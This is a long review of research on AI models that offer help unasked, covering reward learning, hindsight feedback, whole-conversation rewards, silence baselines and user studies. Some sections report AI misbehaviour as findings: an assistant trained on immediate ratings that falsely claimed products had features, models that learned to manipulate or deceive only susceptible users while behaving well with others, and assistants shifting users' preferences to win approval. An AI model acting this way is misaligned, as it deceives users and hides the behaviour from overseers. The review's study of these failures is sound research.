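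Raters were somewhat less likely to choose unusual recommendations, a result closer to the case of Marta's poem, but they judged the recommendations without trying them. Answers with jokes were more likely to be chosen on Reddit but less likely in HH-RLHF, an older dataset of ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, so whether training encourages the limerick may depend on whose ratings the developer uses. These are all correlations, and the differences captured only about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance.

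Raters don't penalise every addition. Chen and colleagues compared PRISM answers to the same request and found that, with other features held equal, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher out of 100. An answer one standard deviation closer in meaning to the request scored 3.7 points higher. Adding a note about the deadline could therefore raise an answer's rating slightly by making it longer, but lower it slightly if the note seemed off topic. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference to ratings, although participants had rated the importance of safety at about 80 out of 100. That may be because counting such phrases is a poor way to measure safety, since the count barely tracked how safe people thought the answers were.

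People express more complicated wishes when they can use their own words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in the PRISM survey wrote about how an AI should behave. Some distinguished what it should do by default from what it should do on request, for example by writing that it "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that comparisons cannot capture such distinctions.

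This seems too strong. A reward model can take account of the request as well as the answer, so it can learn that people prefer jokes only when they ask for them, provided its data include both kinds of request. If everyone in the data asked for jokes, it can't learn how people feel about unrequested ones. The survey question also invited people to say how the AI should adapt to different contexts, which may have prompted some of the distinctions. About 5% asked for humour or enjoyment, but people answered quickly with whatever came to mind, and few would think to request a surprise.

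Developers can correct ratings they think are mistaken. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a site where the public compares chatbots, often preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. Reversing up to 1,000 of these comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other tests. A developer could likewise reverse comparisons in which raters had marked down an answer for mentioning a useful deadline, but the developer would then be deciding what is useful to Marta.

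### Asking after the outcome

Hindsight feedback is a judgement that someone makes of the assistant's help once they know its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain why earlier judgements can be misleading. Let z be the user's state of mind after talking to the assistant, s a possible state of the world, and U(s, z) the benefit she can expect if the world is in that state and she acts on what she now thinks. Then:

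foresight value = Σ b(s | z) · U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) · U(s, z)

Here b is what she believes about the world after the conversation, and P comes from a simulator that doesn't receive what the assistant told her. An assistant can raise the foresight value by making her too optimistic, but it can't raise the hindsight value that way, even if the simulator is sometimes wrong.

Their training method has these steps:

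1. The assistant advises a simulated customer, who decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed.
3. An evaluator, also a language model in these experiments, sees the outcomes of two such conversations and picks the better one.
4. Developers train the assistant on these comparisons in the usual way.

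In the shopping task, the assistant could see the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. When Liang and colleagues trained the assistant on immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose while the real benefit fell below zero. The assistant had learned to say that televisions had features they lacked.

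They then tested two trained assistants with 200 people, using prepared replies in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service out of 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Assistant trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Real benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

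The first column would have given a developer no reason to choose the better assistant.

This is strong evidence against immediate ratings when an assistant can mislead people about what they are getting. It is weaker evidence about unrequested benefits, because every participant started with a requirement. People who bought nothing also received no further information before their second rating. Marta would be in the same position if her assistant said nothing about the refund, and she would still be satisfied after Friday because she wouldn't know what she had missed.

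Hindsight can reveal an omission only if the evaluator sees what would have happened with the other answer. A simulator could probably show this for a refund. For the poem, it would have to predict a year of reading. If it predicted that people who avoid poetry never come to like it, training would discourage the assistant from sending poems to people like Marta.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

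An assistant can also lose a benefit by trying to make each reply look good on its own. If Marta asks for a letter to her landlord, a finished letter looks more helpful than a question about whether she wants her refund, though the question may lead to a better letter. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore score a reply by where the conversation goes next:

reward for a reply = average of R over simulated continuations

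R = success at the user's goal + engagement − cost of length

One language model plays a user with a hidden goal, and another rates engagement from 0 to 1. A penalty grows with the amount of text the user reads and writes, up to a maximum of 1. Wu and colleagues found that simulating two further turns gave a good balance between performance and computation.

In one of their examples, a user wanted a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model's program also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not requested. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred this answer because it looked more complete, but the final program failed. The assistant trained on whole conversations first asked the user about these choices, and its program passed every test. Immediate ratings can also reward unrequested additions that do harm.

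Wu and colleagues compared the trained assistant with the same model instructed to be proactive. The model was small, and the trained version did only slightly better on programming tasks, where 13% of its programs passed against 11%, and on mathematics problems, where it got 16.5% right against 12.5%. The difference in interactivity scores on writing tasks was much larger, at 92 out of 100 against 62, but training had directly rewarded engagement.

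In a further study, 201 people each wrote a document with CollabLLM, the original model, or a third assistant told to be proactive. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. People finished 10.4% sooner with it than with the original model, and 15.6% sooner than with the proactive assistant, which asked more unnecessary questions. One participant praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of", but others complained that it asked for information they had already given. On a separate test, it answered clear questions directly 72% of the time, compared with 90% for the original model.

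Even so, the reward depends on a simulated user's goal that is fixed from the start. In the writing task, the goal is an existing article, and the success score measures how closely the final document resembles it, so an idea that would have improved on the article lowers the score. Like the Minecraft assistant with its hidden house, CollabLLM is rewarded for discovering what a user already wants but gets little reward for introducing her to something new.

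### Comparing help with silence

A silence baseline is a comparison with what would have happened had the assistant done nothing unasked. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, propose that assistants learn to estimate this difference:

Δ = max Q(a) − Q(silence)

Here a is any permitted question, suggestion or action, and Q is the total value the assistant expects from it. Q includes immediate benefits and long-term ones that the user endorses, minus the drawbacks of interruptions, questions, mistakes and lost privacy. The assistant speaks only if Δ is above zero. Because Q measures the amount of value rather than the number of comparisons won, the warning that loses 95% of its comparisons has a Δ of 4.

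Silence has value because the assistant may be able to help later. Suppose telling Marta about the refund at two in the morning is worth 8, allowing for the chance that she is too tired to take it in, and telling her at breakfast is worth 9. Δ is then −1, so the assistant should wait, even though telling her now would be much better than never telling her. On Thursday night, waiting is worth far less because the deadline is the next day.

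Tang and colleagues also treat permission separately from expected benefit. If the assistant isn't authorised to write to the landlord, it can't do so however large the expected benefit, though it may still ask for authorisation. Advocates of restraint should prefer this to a penalty, which a large enough refund could outweigh.

Q(silence) is hard to measure. An assistant may get feedback on a bad suggestion, but when it stays silent, it gets none on whether the user needed help. Tang and colleagues call this selective feedback and warn against using acceptance as the reward, because the assistant would learn to offer help wherever people accept it most readily.

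In *HALO* (2026), people judged the decisions of two Gemini models at the same 623 moments, including decisions to hold back. The model that intervened more often gained 5.9 points from interventions that people accepted but lost 20.7 points from occasions when they would have approved of holding back. Counting only accepted interventions would have favoured the worse model.

Some researchers estimate the baseline by simulation. *DICE* (2026) defines the value of a tutor's intervention as the student's expected progress with it minus the expected progress without it. For each option, the student's further work is simulated several times, and a language model judges the progress. *See, Foresee, Act* (2026) describes a shop assistant that forecasts the results of each of its options, including holding back.

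The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), standard interventions in students' work produced a net accuracy gain of 0.20. On code debugging the gain was 0.17, but it rose to 0.24 when students had to stop and answer immediately. So letting students keep working after the intervention gave no advantage on those problems.

More directly, an assistant could add an optional extra to a random half of a large set of replies, then ask all the users a month later how things had gone. Detecting rare benefits requires large samples. For the warning in the example, 100 tenants in each group would give a result less than two standard errors from zero, while 1,000 in each would give one nearly six standard errors away. Real outcomes would also vary for other reasons, so the groups would have to be even larger. It would be acceptable to withhold limericks this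 way, but not to hide known refunds from half of the tenants.

### Approval that the assistant has produced

All these methods depend at some point on a judgement of how well things turned out. If that judgement comes from the user, an assistant can get a more favourable one by helping her or by changing what she approves of. This is the main objection to learning from approval after the fact.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse the problem using a reward function that can change over time. They write it as R_θ, where θ is everything that affects how a person evaluates events, including her beliefs, emotions and preferences. The assistant's actions can change both θ and the world.

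In the paper's main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 now, but would rate it at +100 once he believed them. If the assistant adds up his reactions as they occur, the total is −100 after the first time, 0 after the second and +100 after the third. An assistant that considers only his final opinion has reason to convert him at once.

Marta's poem can have the same mathematical form, since she would rather not read it now but will want more after reading it. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable when the same numbers come with a different story. Marta's pattern of approvals may therefore be the same as Bob's, or as that of Parfit's addict if the drug also made the addict glad to take it. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how the person's attitude changed and whether the new attitude rests on false beliefs.

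Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary training on human ratings to relying on a person's final opinion, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Simulated hindsight solves only part of this problem, by stopping an assistant from gaining by raising false expectations. Liang and colleagues' model still treats the person's underlying preferences as fixed. If Bob really enjoys his new beliefs, he will sincerely give good ratings in hindsight.

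Rewarding longer conversations can expose the harm done by clickbait, which pleases users once and then makes them distrust the recommendations. But it also gives the assistant time to gain from influence that works slowly.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate or deceive users whose approval they could win that way. When only 2% of users were susceptible, a model could learn to identify them and behave well with everyone else, which makes the problem hard to detect from average behavior. Further safety training and filtering the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

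The experiments show that a few exploitable users can be enough to produce such manipulation, but not how common it is in real assistants, because the researchers chose simulated users whose feedback rewarded bad behaviour. Many people would object to far milder influence. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's analysis, 18% of respondents opposed AI that is biased or tries to influence its users, more than opposed anything else.

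### Which surprises the safeguards exclude

An obvious safeguard is to count a benefit only if the user endorses it both beforehand and afterwards. The first condition rules out Bob's conspiracy theories, which his earlier self would reject. The second is needed for cases like one that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. He would approve of an assistant that pushed him into it beforehand, but not afterwards.

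Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which every self the person could become must consider the assistant's behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, they choose one that can't be improved for any of these selves without making it worse for another. They also consider judging the assistant's behaviour by the preferences the person would have developed without it.

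| What the safeguard requires | Refund | Poem | Advice to sleep | Limerick | Bob's conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the particular thing, before and after | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed, but spoiled | Excluded |
| A general invitation before, and approval of the thing after | Allowed | Allowed if the invitation covers it | Excluded if she never comes to agree | Allowed | Allowed if the invitation covers them |
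| Every possible self prefers it to silence | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |
| Approval by the preferences she would have had anyway | Allowed | Excluded, unless she would have found poetry herself | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |

The refund passes every test because every version of Marta wants her money. The limerick does well when the test measures how much she would enjoy the outcome, because her taste for jokes doesn't have to change. It does badly only when someone has to describe it to her first. The poem does worst, because the rules that reliably protect Bob also exclude it. Bob's change and the one the poem brings about both begin with something the person didn't want beforehand.

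Carroll and colleagues accept that their unanimity rule may often permit only inaction, because one possible self who dislikes a change can veto it, however much the others would gain. A general invitation permits more, but it allows the poem by giving up some of the rule's protection. Bob might readily agree to see "interesting things" now and then.

An assistant can also manipulate approval given beforehand through how it asks, and it has an incentive to do so if developers reward it for getting a yes both before and after a change. To prevent this, someone other than the assistant would have to write the question, and the user would need to know what kinds of change she was agreeing to.

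An outside judge could help distinguish the poem from the conspiracy theories. A friend of Marta's could see that the poem contained nothing false, that she was free to stop, and that she still had time for other people. But Carroll and colleagues are right that choosing whose point of view to privilege is a moral decision. The friend might also think a year spent on one poet was wasted.

A more modest option is to let the assistant send Marta an occasional poem but reward it only for how much she enjoys the poem that night, not for any lasting change in her tastes. This would weaken the incentive to change her, but it wouldn't remove every incentive to influence her, since clickbait also works by pleasing people immediately. The assistant would also have no reason to prefer a poet she might read for years to one who amuses her for a minute.

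## Whether users gain when assistants help unasked

Researchers have built many assistants that help people unasked, and most report good results. The strength of this evidence depends on who judged the help and what they compared it with. In several studies, one language model played the user and another judged the assistant's replies, so no person received any help.

### Simulated users with lists of needs

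*Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAct, an assistant that works between a user's messages. After each reply, it predicts what the user may need next. It scores each prediction for relevance, timeliness, how little the assistant already knows about the matter, and how much an answer would add. If the score is at least 60 out of 100, ProAct looks up the answer. It can then tell the user at once, keep the answer for a later reply, or store it in case the user asks.

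To test it, Hu and colleagues wrote ProActEval, a benchmark of 200 scenarios. Each scenario has a sheet of invented facts and an ordered list of things the user needs to know. In one, a 23-year-old analyst with a first pay packet wants to know how much the employer will add to pension contributions. The list marks how to enrol as a question that is predictable from that point on. A language model plays the analyst and works down the list, skipping anything the assistant has already covered. Another language model checks the replies against the fact sheet and the list.

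| Average result | No preparation | Undirected preparation | Preparation for predicted needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the user had to ask | 9.14 | 9.04 | 8.08 |
| Turns until the assistant had covered everything essential | 8.11 | 8.04 | 6.91 |
| Predictable needs met in advance | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Claims without support | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.5% |

ProAct reduced the number of questions by nearly 12%, but by only about 1% when it did background research without first predicting what the user would need. Undirected research therefore helped little. When Hu and colleagues gave ProAct four times as many searches on 50 of the scenarios, it anticipated 43% of the predictable needs instead of 25%, but the number of questions did not fall steadily as the searches increased.

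Anticipating many more needs saved simulated users little effort in a comparison between ProAct and an earlier system, ProactiveAgent. ProAct anticipated 703 of the 1,572 predictable needs and ProactiveAgent only 32, but users asked on average only a third of a question less per conversation with ProAct.

The benchmark's measure of effort also leaves out reading. If a user has to read four paragraphs of pension rules that she will never need, this counts as no effort because she didn't ask a question. The refund warning lost 95% of its comparisons because of the same kind of small, common inconvenience.

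An assistant scored against a list of needs gets credit only for benefits that the list's writers foresaw. If they had written a scenario about Marta's letter, they would probably have marked the refund deadline as predictable once she asked for a translation, so an assistant would score for mentioning it. They would be unlikely to list a poem, so an assistant that added one would get no credit. It might also lose marks, because ProActEval counts content that can't be traced to the fact sheet as a hallucination. Hu and colleagues describe their results as controlled evidence, not as a guarantee that a real personal assistant would do as well.

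In *PROPER Agents*, Kaur, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a model instead of a fixed list to suggest considerations that a user hadn't mentioned. They trained it on successful past conversations. Their system works a few of its suggestions into an ordinary answer. GPT-5 marked the answers out of 5 and rated the expanded ones higher than the same small model's ordinary ones about 84% of the time, across medical questions, shopping and programming problems. With a small Llama model, the average mark for medical answers rose from 2.19 to 3.86. The expanded answers also beat GPT-4's on 70% of medical questions but lost to them on 69% of programming problems, where the task already specifies most of what matters.

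GPT-5's marking scheme gave credit for appropriate proactive guidance, so it partly rewarded the system for doing what Kaur and colleagues had built it to do. It is hard to agree with GPT-5's marking of one example, in which someone with type 1 diabetes asks what would probably happen if they caught the coronavirus. GPT-5 gave the highest mark to the expanded answer, which mentioned vaccination, other conditions that raise the risk, and avoiding crowds. But only GPT-4's answer said that the person might need more insulin and closer monitoring, which a patient could well have found more useful. Kaur and colleagues accept that such a judge may favour certain styles of writing and cannot replace asking people whether the answers satisfied them.

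Simulation may be better at teaching an assistant how users like to receive help. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, simulated a week in the lives of 1,000 invented people and trained an assistant on the preferences they expressed. Four of the five kinds of preference concern how to help: when to interrupt, how much to do without asking, what tone to use, and how to adapt to the setting. The fifth concerns which areas of life matter most to the user. The assistant then uses simple feedback to adjust to each real user. When 34 people tried it in scenarios typical of phone use, they more often preferred the personalised responses, and reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as the assistant adapted to them. This is good evidence that an assistant can learn how real people like to receive help by training on invented ones, but little evidence of which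 help benefits them.

### People at work with a proactive assistant

Programming is a good setting for testing unrequested help with people because the assistant can see the work as it develops. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Mozannar and Zhu (2024) equipped a programming environment with an assistant that offers suggestions unasked. They found significant benefits, although how much people used the assistant and how well it worked depended on details of its design.

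Writing is a harder test, since a writer who pauses may be stuck or may be thinking. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a week-long Google DeepMind study in which 16 employees of a large software company used AI "thought partners" for their own writing. Each person set up partners for particular jobs, such as requesting evidence for unsupported claims. When the writer paused, finished a sentence or selected some text, a language model checked whether any partner had a relevant suggestion. If so, a small tag appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds. Clicking it opened the suggestion, usually a question.

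The partners displayed 1,100 tags in 66 writing sessions, and the writers opened 42% of them. In 244 cases the writers then had the partner write or revise something, and they kept the result 206 times. So fewer than one tag in five led to text that the writer accepted. The writers still rated the partners' helpfulness at 8.1 out of 10 on average, and their satisfaction rose by about a third of a point with each session over the week.

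The writers gave all these ratings, and Zhang and colleagues had no comparison group that wrote without partners. An average of 8.1 shows that people liked the help, but their essays might have been as good without it. The partners also scored "excellent" on the System Usability Scale, a short questionnaire. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, point out that researchers have validated this scale only for systems that wait for the user to act. It may miss what matters most about a proactive system, such as whether it speaks at the right moment and whether people feel in control.

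The writers had also designed their own partners, so the help wasn't entirely uninvited. It was much as if Marta had told her assistant to surprise her now and then. Still, some of them received ideas they could not have asked for. One writer called a suggested link between Buddhist and Abrahamic ideas "an eye opener". A software engineer was writing about memory leaks, in which a program fails to release memory, when a partner suggested a connection with databases that had never occurred to him. These cases are the closest to Marta's poem among the studies of assistants.

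The partners' questions preserved people's sense of control, but they failed when the writer lacked the knowledge to answer. One participant objected that "you actually have to tell me what I missed". An assistant therefore can't always replace information with a tactful hint. Asking Marta whether she has considered the back of the letter would be a poor substitute for telling her about Friday.

Better-controlled evidence on writing is mixed. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) reports that unrequested help from the system significantly improved expressiveness but made no significant difference to most other measures, including workload. People also had trouble with its timing and with feeling in control. Zhang and colleagues cite another experiment, in which a person played the part of the AI and made suggestions while someone else wrote a story. It found evidence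 that the suggestions made writers more creative. This suggests that well-chosen ideas can help, and that much of the difficulty is getting software to choose them.

Choosing what help to offer is easier when a task has a fixed order. *Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built into a pair of glasses that follows what the wearer is doing, such as making tea, and displays advice about the current or next step. Of the 20 people who tried it, 90% said they found it useful, and those unfamiliar with the task agreed most strongly. Few sensible steps can follow checking the temperature of the water, so the wearer's needs are easier to predict than those of someone who has just read a heating bill and could want almost anything.

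### Bad timing and bad advice

The least welcome assistant in these studies was PEARL, which Li, Maram and colleagues (*Oops, Not Now*, 2026) built for a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming. Ten people with computer science degrees played one level with PEARL and another with a tool they could consult at any time to see other players' solutions. Unless players turned off its automatic comments, PEARL commented every time they made a new link between parts of the puzzle, with no minimum interval between comments.

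At least five of the ten players minimised or abandoned PEARL. Frustration scores averaged 56.5 with PEARL and 43.2 with the other tool. PEARL also scored slightly lower for usefulness, at 4.57 out of 7 against 4.98. Because there were only ten players, Li and colleagues rightly treat these figures as descriptive and don't test them for significance.

Four players objected to the interruptions. One said PEARL broke in while he was placing a piece, and another said it gave feedback on changes he hadn't finished making. Two of the four still valued the information PEARL could give them about their position in the puzzle. Li and colleagues conclude that players rarely objected to the content of the help.

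Their interviews suggest that the content was a bigger problem than this. Three players found PEARL's responses generic or repetitive, and at least two of those weren't among the four who complained about interruptions. Better timing would have done nothing for them. The complaints fall into groups that call for different remedies:

| Complaint | What happened to a player | What might help |
|---|---|---|
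| Bad timing | PEARL gave advice while he was still placing a piece | Waiting until he has finished |
| Poor substance | Its responses kept following the same script | Better advice |
| Both | It commented on a piece the player had already removed | Checking the board again before speaking |
| Taking over | It told a player the answer before he had asked | Letting him try first |

Telling a player the answer to a puzzle can be unwelcome even when the answer is correct and he has nothing else to do, because he was playing in order to find it himself. Two players felt that unsolicited help spoiled the fun. Marta, by contrast, doesn't care about working out for herself whether she is owed €300.

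Even people find it difficult to time unrequested help well. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) describes a pilot in which a researcher pretended to be an AI assistant. The researcher watched the screens of 14 people and listened to them think aloud as they explored a public dashboard about fatal police use of force. The participants took up 38 (54%) of the researcher's 70 unrequested interventions. The others often came at the wrong moment, or offered help when it would have been better to ask first.

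Khan and colleagues then built an assistant called SpotMe and tested it with 16 people using the same dashboard. Every 15 seconds, SpotMe reviewed the last half-minute of screenshots, speech and clicks, and decided whether to help, ask, or say nothing. Afterwards, 15 of the 16 agreed that its help fitted what they were trying to do, and 13 agreed that it generally intervened at appropriate moments. As in the writing study, the users judged the help themselves, and nobody worked without the assistant for comparison.

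Some benefits don't depend on the user's opinion. During the pilot, one participant read out that 70% of the incidents involved Black people, when the chart showed 35%. The supposed assistant corrected the figure, which left the participant better informed, whatever they thought of the interruption. Counting such corrections, along with any mistaken ones, would give firmer evidence of benefit than asking people how helpful an assistant was.

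SpotMe also showed users some of the occasions when it had chosen to stay silent, and explained why. This is a useful step towards a silence baseline, because people normally don't know what an assistant has kept from them. All 16 participants said it helped them understand SpotMe's decisions, though they didn't always agree with them. One told it, "Don't stay silent next time." Khan and colleagues report a similar effect with Codellaborator, an assistant for programmers that Pu, Lazaro and colleagues built in *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025). Its users became more aware of what the AI was doing when they could see its activity. A list of silences can't show what the assistant missed, though. If neither Marta nor her assistant noticed the refund on the back of the letter, she would find nothing wrong with the list.

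At the end, participants chose the settings they would want on their own computers. Seven would let SpotMe help directly, four wanted it to ask first, two wanted it to stay silent unless asked, and three said it would depend on the situation. Those who wanted it to ask first mostly wanted to finish their own thoughts. One of the two who chose silence would still want SpotMe to step in if she were completely misreading the data.

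Well-timed and accurate help can still be unwelcome if it steers people. One participant switched off SpotMe's interpretations of the data because it seemed "kind of risky" to have an AI tell him what to think about the patterns. Another wanted suggestions about where to look next, but worried that they would send her to one state when she might otherwise have chosen another. The assistant can also create extra work for people. One participant highlighted text on purpose because he knew SpotMe tracked his clicks. Another thought it would be tiring to make herself understood by clicking and scrolling if SpotMe could no longer hear her. A helpfulness rating might not reflect this effort.

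### Recommendations nobody asked for

Recommender systems, which suggest films, products and other things based on people's past choices, have made unrequested suggestions for much longer than AI assistants have. Their designers call a pleasant surprise serendipity, but have no agreed definition of it. Most require a recommendation to be both relevant and unexpected, as the poet was for Marta, and some also consider whether it was new to the person. The sequel to a film someone loved is relevant but hardly unexpected, and a film picked at random is probably unexpected but irrelevant.

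Pleasant surprises seem to be fairly rare. In a survey on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, 481 people answered questions about how serendipitous particular films had been for them. Tokutake, Okamoto and colleagues (2025), in *A Universal Framework for Offline Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, averaged the answers in each of 2,150 responses into a score from 1 to 5. About 10% of the responses (221) scored 4 or 5, while 62% scored 1 or 2.

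Suppose, as before, that a welcome offer is worth 10 units to Marta and the effort of considering each offer counts as 1. If an assistant's suggestions did no better than these films, she would only just break even. To leave her better off, the assistant would have to choose better or make its suggestions very easy to ignore, like the fading tags in the writing study.

To choose better, it would need some way to predict what will surprise a person pleasantly. Because surveys are expensive, designers of recommenders usually rely on formulas such as this one:

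serendipity = λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × unexpectedness

The system estimates relevance from what the person has chosen before and unexpectedness from how much the item differs from those choices. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. In *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, Kang, Zhao and Chen (2025) compared four formulas with real users' judgements. They used the MovieLens survey and a much larger one from the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, in which 11,383 people said how pleasantly surprised they were by a recommended product.

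| Method | Correlation with shoppers' ratings | Correlation with film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A formula of the kind above, with 70% of the weight on relevance | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| The best of the four formulas | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4, shown five examples | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Kang and colleagues combined several language models, added further information, and reached a correlation of 0.215, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. That is a large improvement on the formulas, but it accounts for less than 5% of the variation in people's ratings.

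One reason for the poor agreement may be that the formulas treat everyone's past the same way. An item unlike anything a person has chosen could be a discovery or something she has sensibly avoided for years. Marta's record would contain no poetry whether she had yet to discover it or had been avoiding it. Kang and colleagues also suspect that fixed weights contribute, because people may differ in how much novelty they enjoy.

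Designers who rely on such scores can easily misjudge which system surprises people. Tokutake and colleagues used a language model to compare two ordinary recommenders with four designed for serendipity. None of the four consistently did best. An ordinary recommender had the largest share of serendipitous items in its top twenty for films, and one of the specialised systems did for beauty products.

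The judge was weak, so this doesn't show that designing for serendipity is pointless. When Tokutake and colleagues tested it on the MovieLens survey, it correctly sorted 47% of the responses into serendipitous, neutral and not serendipitous. Answering "not serendipitous" every time would have been correct for about 62%. Current models are far ahead of those in both papers and may well do better. But a developer who wants to train an assistant to give pleasant surprises should first check the automatic judge against the judgments of people who have received such surprises.

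Users rated how surprised and pleased they were, but the surveys didn't measure whether a shopper was still using the product a month later or would have been happier with something predictable. A randomised trial lasting several months could test both.

### Benefits that arrive late or rarely

Marta's love of the poet took a year to develop. Most of the studies of assistants lasted a single session, and the writing study lasted a week. Researchers wouldn't have noticed her benefit in that time, though they might have recorded that she opened a tag once.

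Companies with proactive assistants on the market could study their users for much longer. Google's Proactive Assistance, a feature of Gemini, makes suggestions before the user asks, based on notifications, screen contents and apps such as Gmail and Calendar. Dataconomy reports that the feature processes this information on the user's device and that Google doesn't use it for training or human review. This is a sensible way to protect privacy, but it makes outcomes harder to study. Google can't simply read a user's later messages to see whether a suggestion worked out, so it would have to ask.

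The number of people who use such a feature is easier to obtain but much less informative. Someone might leave it on because it once saved her from missing a flight, or because she doesn't know how to turn it off. For a dot that monitors prices for drops, the number of refunds users receive would be a better measure, though OpenAI would still need to subtract the refunds they would have claimed without it.

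Small studies are also likely to miss benefits that are large but rare. If one tenant in twenty needs the refund warning, there is a 44% chance that a study of 16 tenants includes nobody who needs it. The researchers would then record the annoyance the warning caused but not its benefit.

Even a study with many interventions can miss rare benefits. If one in every thousand suggestions brought a great benefit, there would be a one-in-three chance that none of the 1,100 in the writing study did. If one did, it would barely affect the results. Raising the helpfulness rating of a single session from 8 to 10 would increase the average across all 66 sessions by 0.03. Researchers would be better able to detect rare benefits by asking people about the most valuable thing the assistant did and checking what came of it.

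### Work that people would have done themselves

ProActEval treats every question that a user doesn't have to ask as a gain. Usually it is, but people also learn by asking. A young analyst who has to work out what to ask about a pension may know what to ask about a mortgage ten years later. An assistant that anticipates each question saves the analyst time but may leave them more dependent on it.

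Several participants worried that an assistant's help could weaken their own abilities. One writer in Zhang and colleagues' study avoided the button that made a partner write the text, because he wanted suggestions that would help him go deeper. He thought people would click it every time if it were always there, and that this would limit their creativity. Such worries may be exaggerated, since people have had similar ones about calculators. But the helpfulness ratings could not show whether he was right, because people can be grateful for help that leaves them less able to manage without it.

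Li and colleagues did test their players on parallel programming, and the average score was 5.5 out of 8. But each player took the test once, after using both PEARL and the other tool, so the result can't show whether either tool helped or hindered learning. A better design would give different groups different kinds of help, then compare how well they do without it.

In Marta's case, a study could compare tenants whose assistants draft every claim with tenants whose assistants only point out the deadline. A year later, both groups would receive a new heating letter and handle it without help. If the second group did much better, that would count against drafting claims for people who are trying to learn the language. It would matter less to a tenant who has never wanted to learn how to handle heating letters and is happy to leave them to the assistant permanently.
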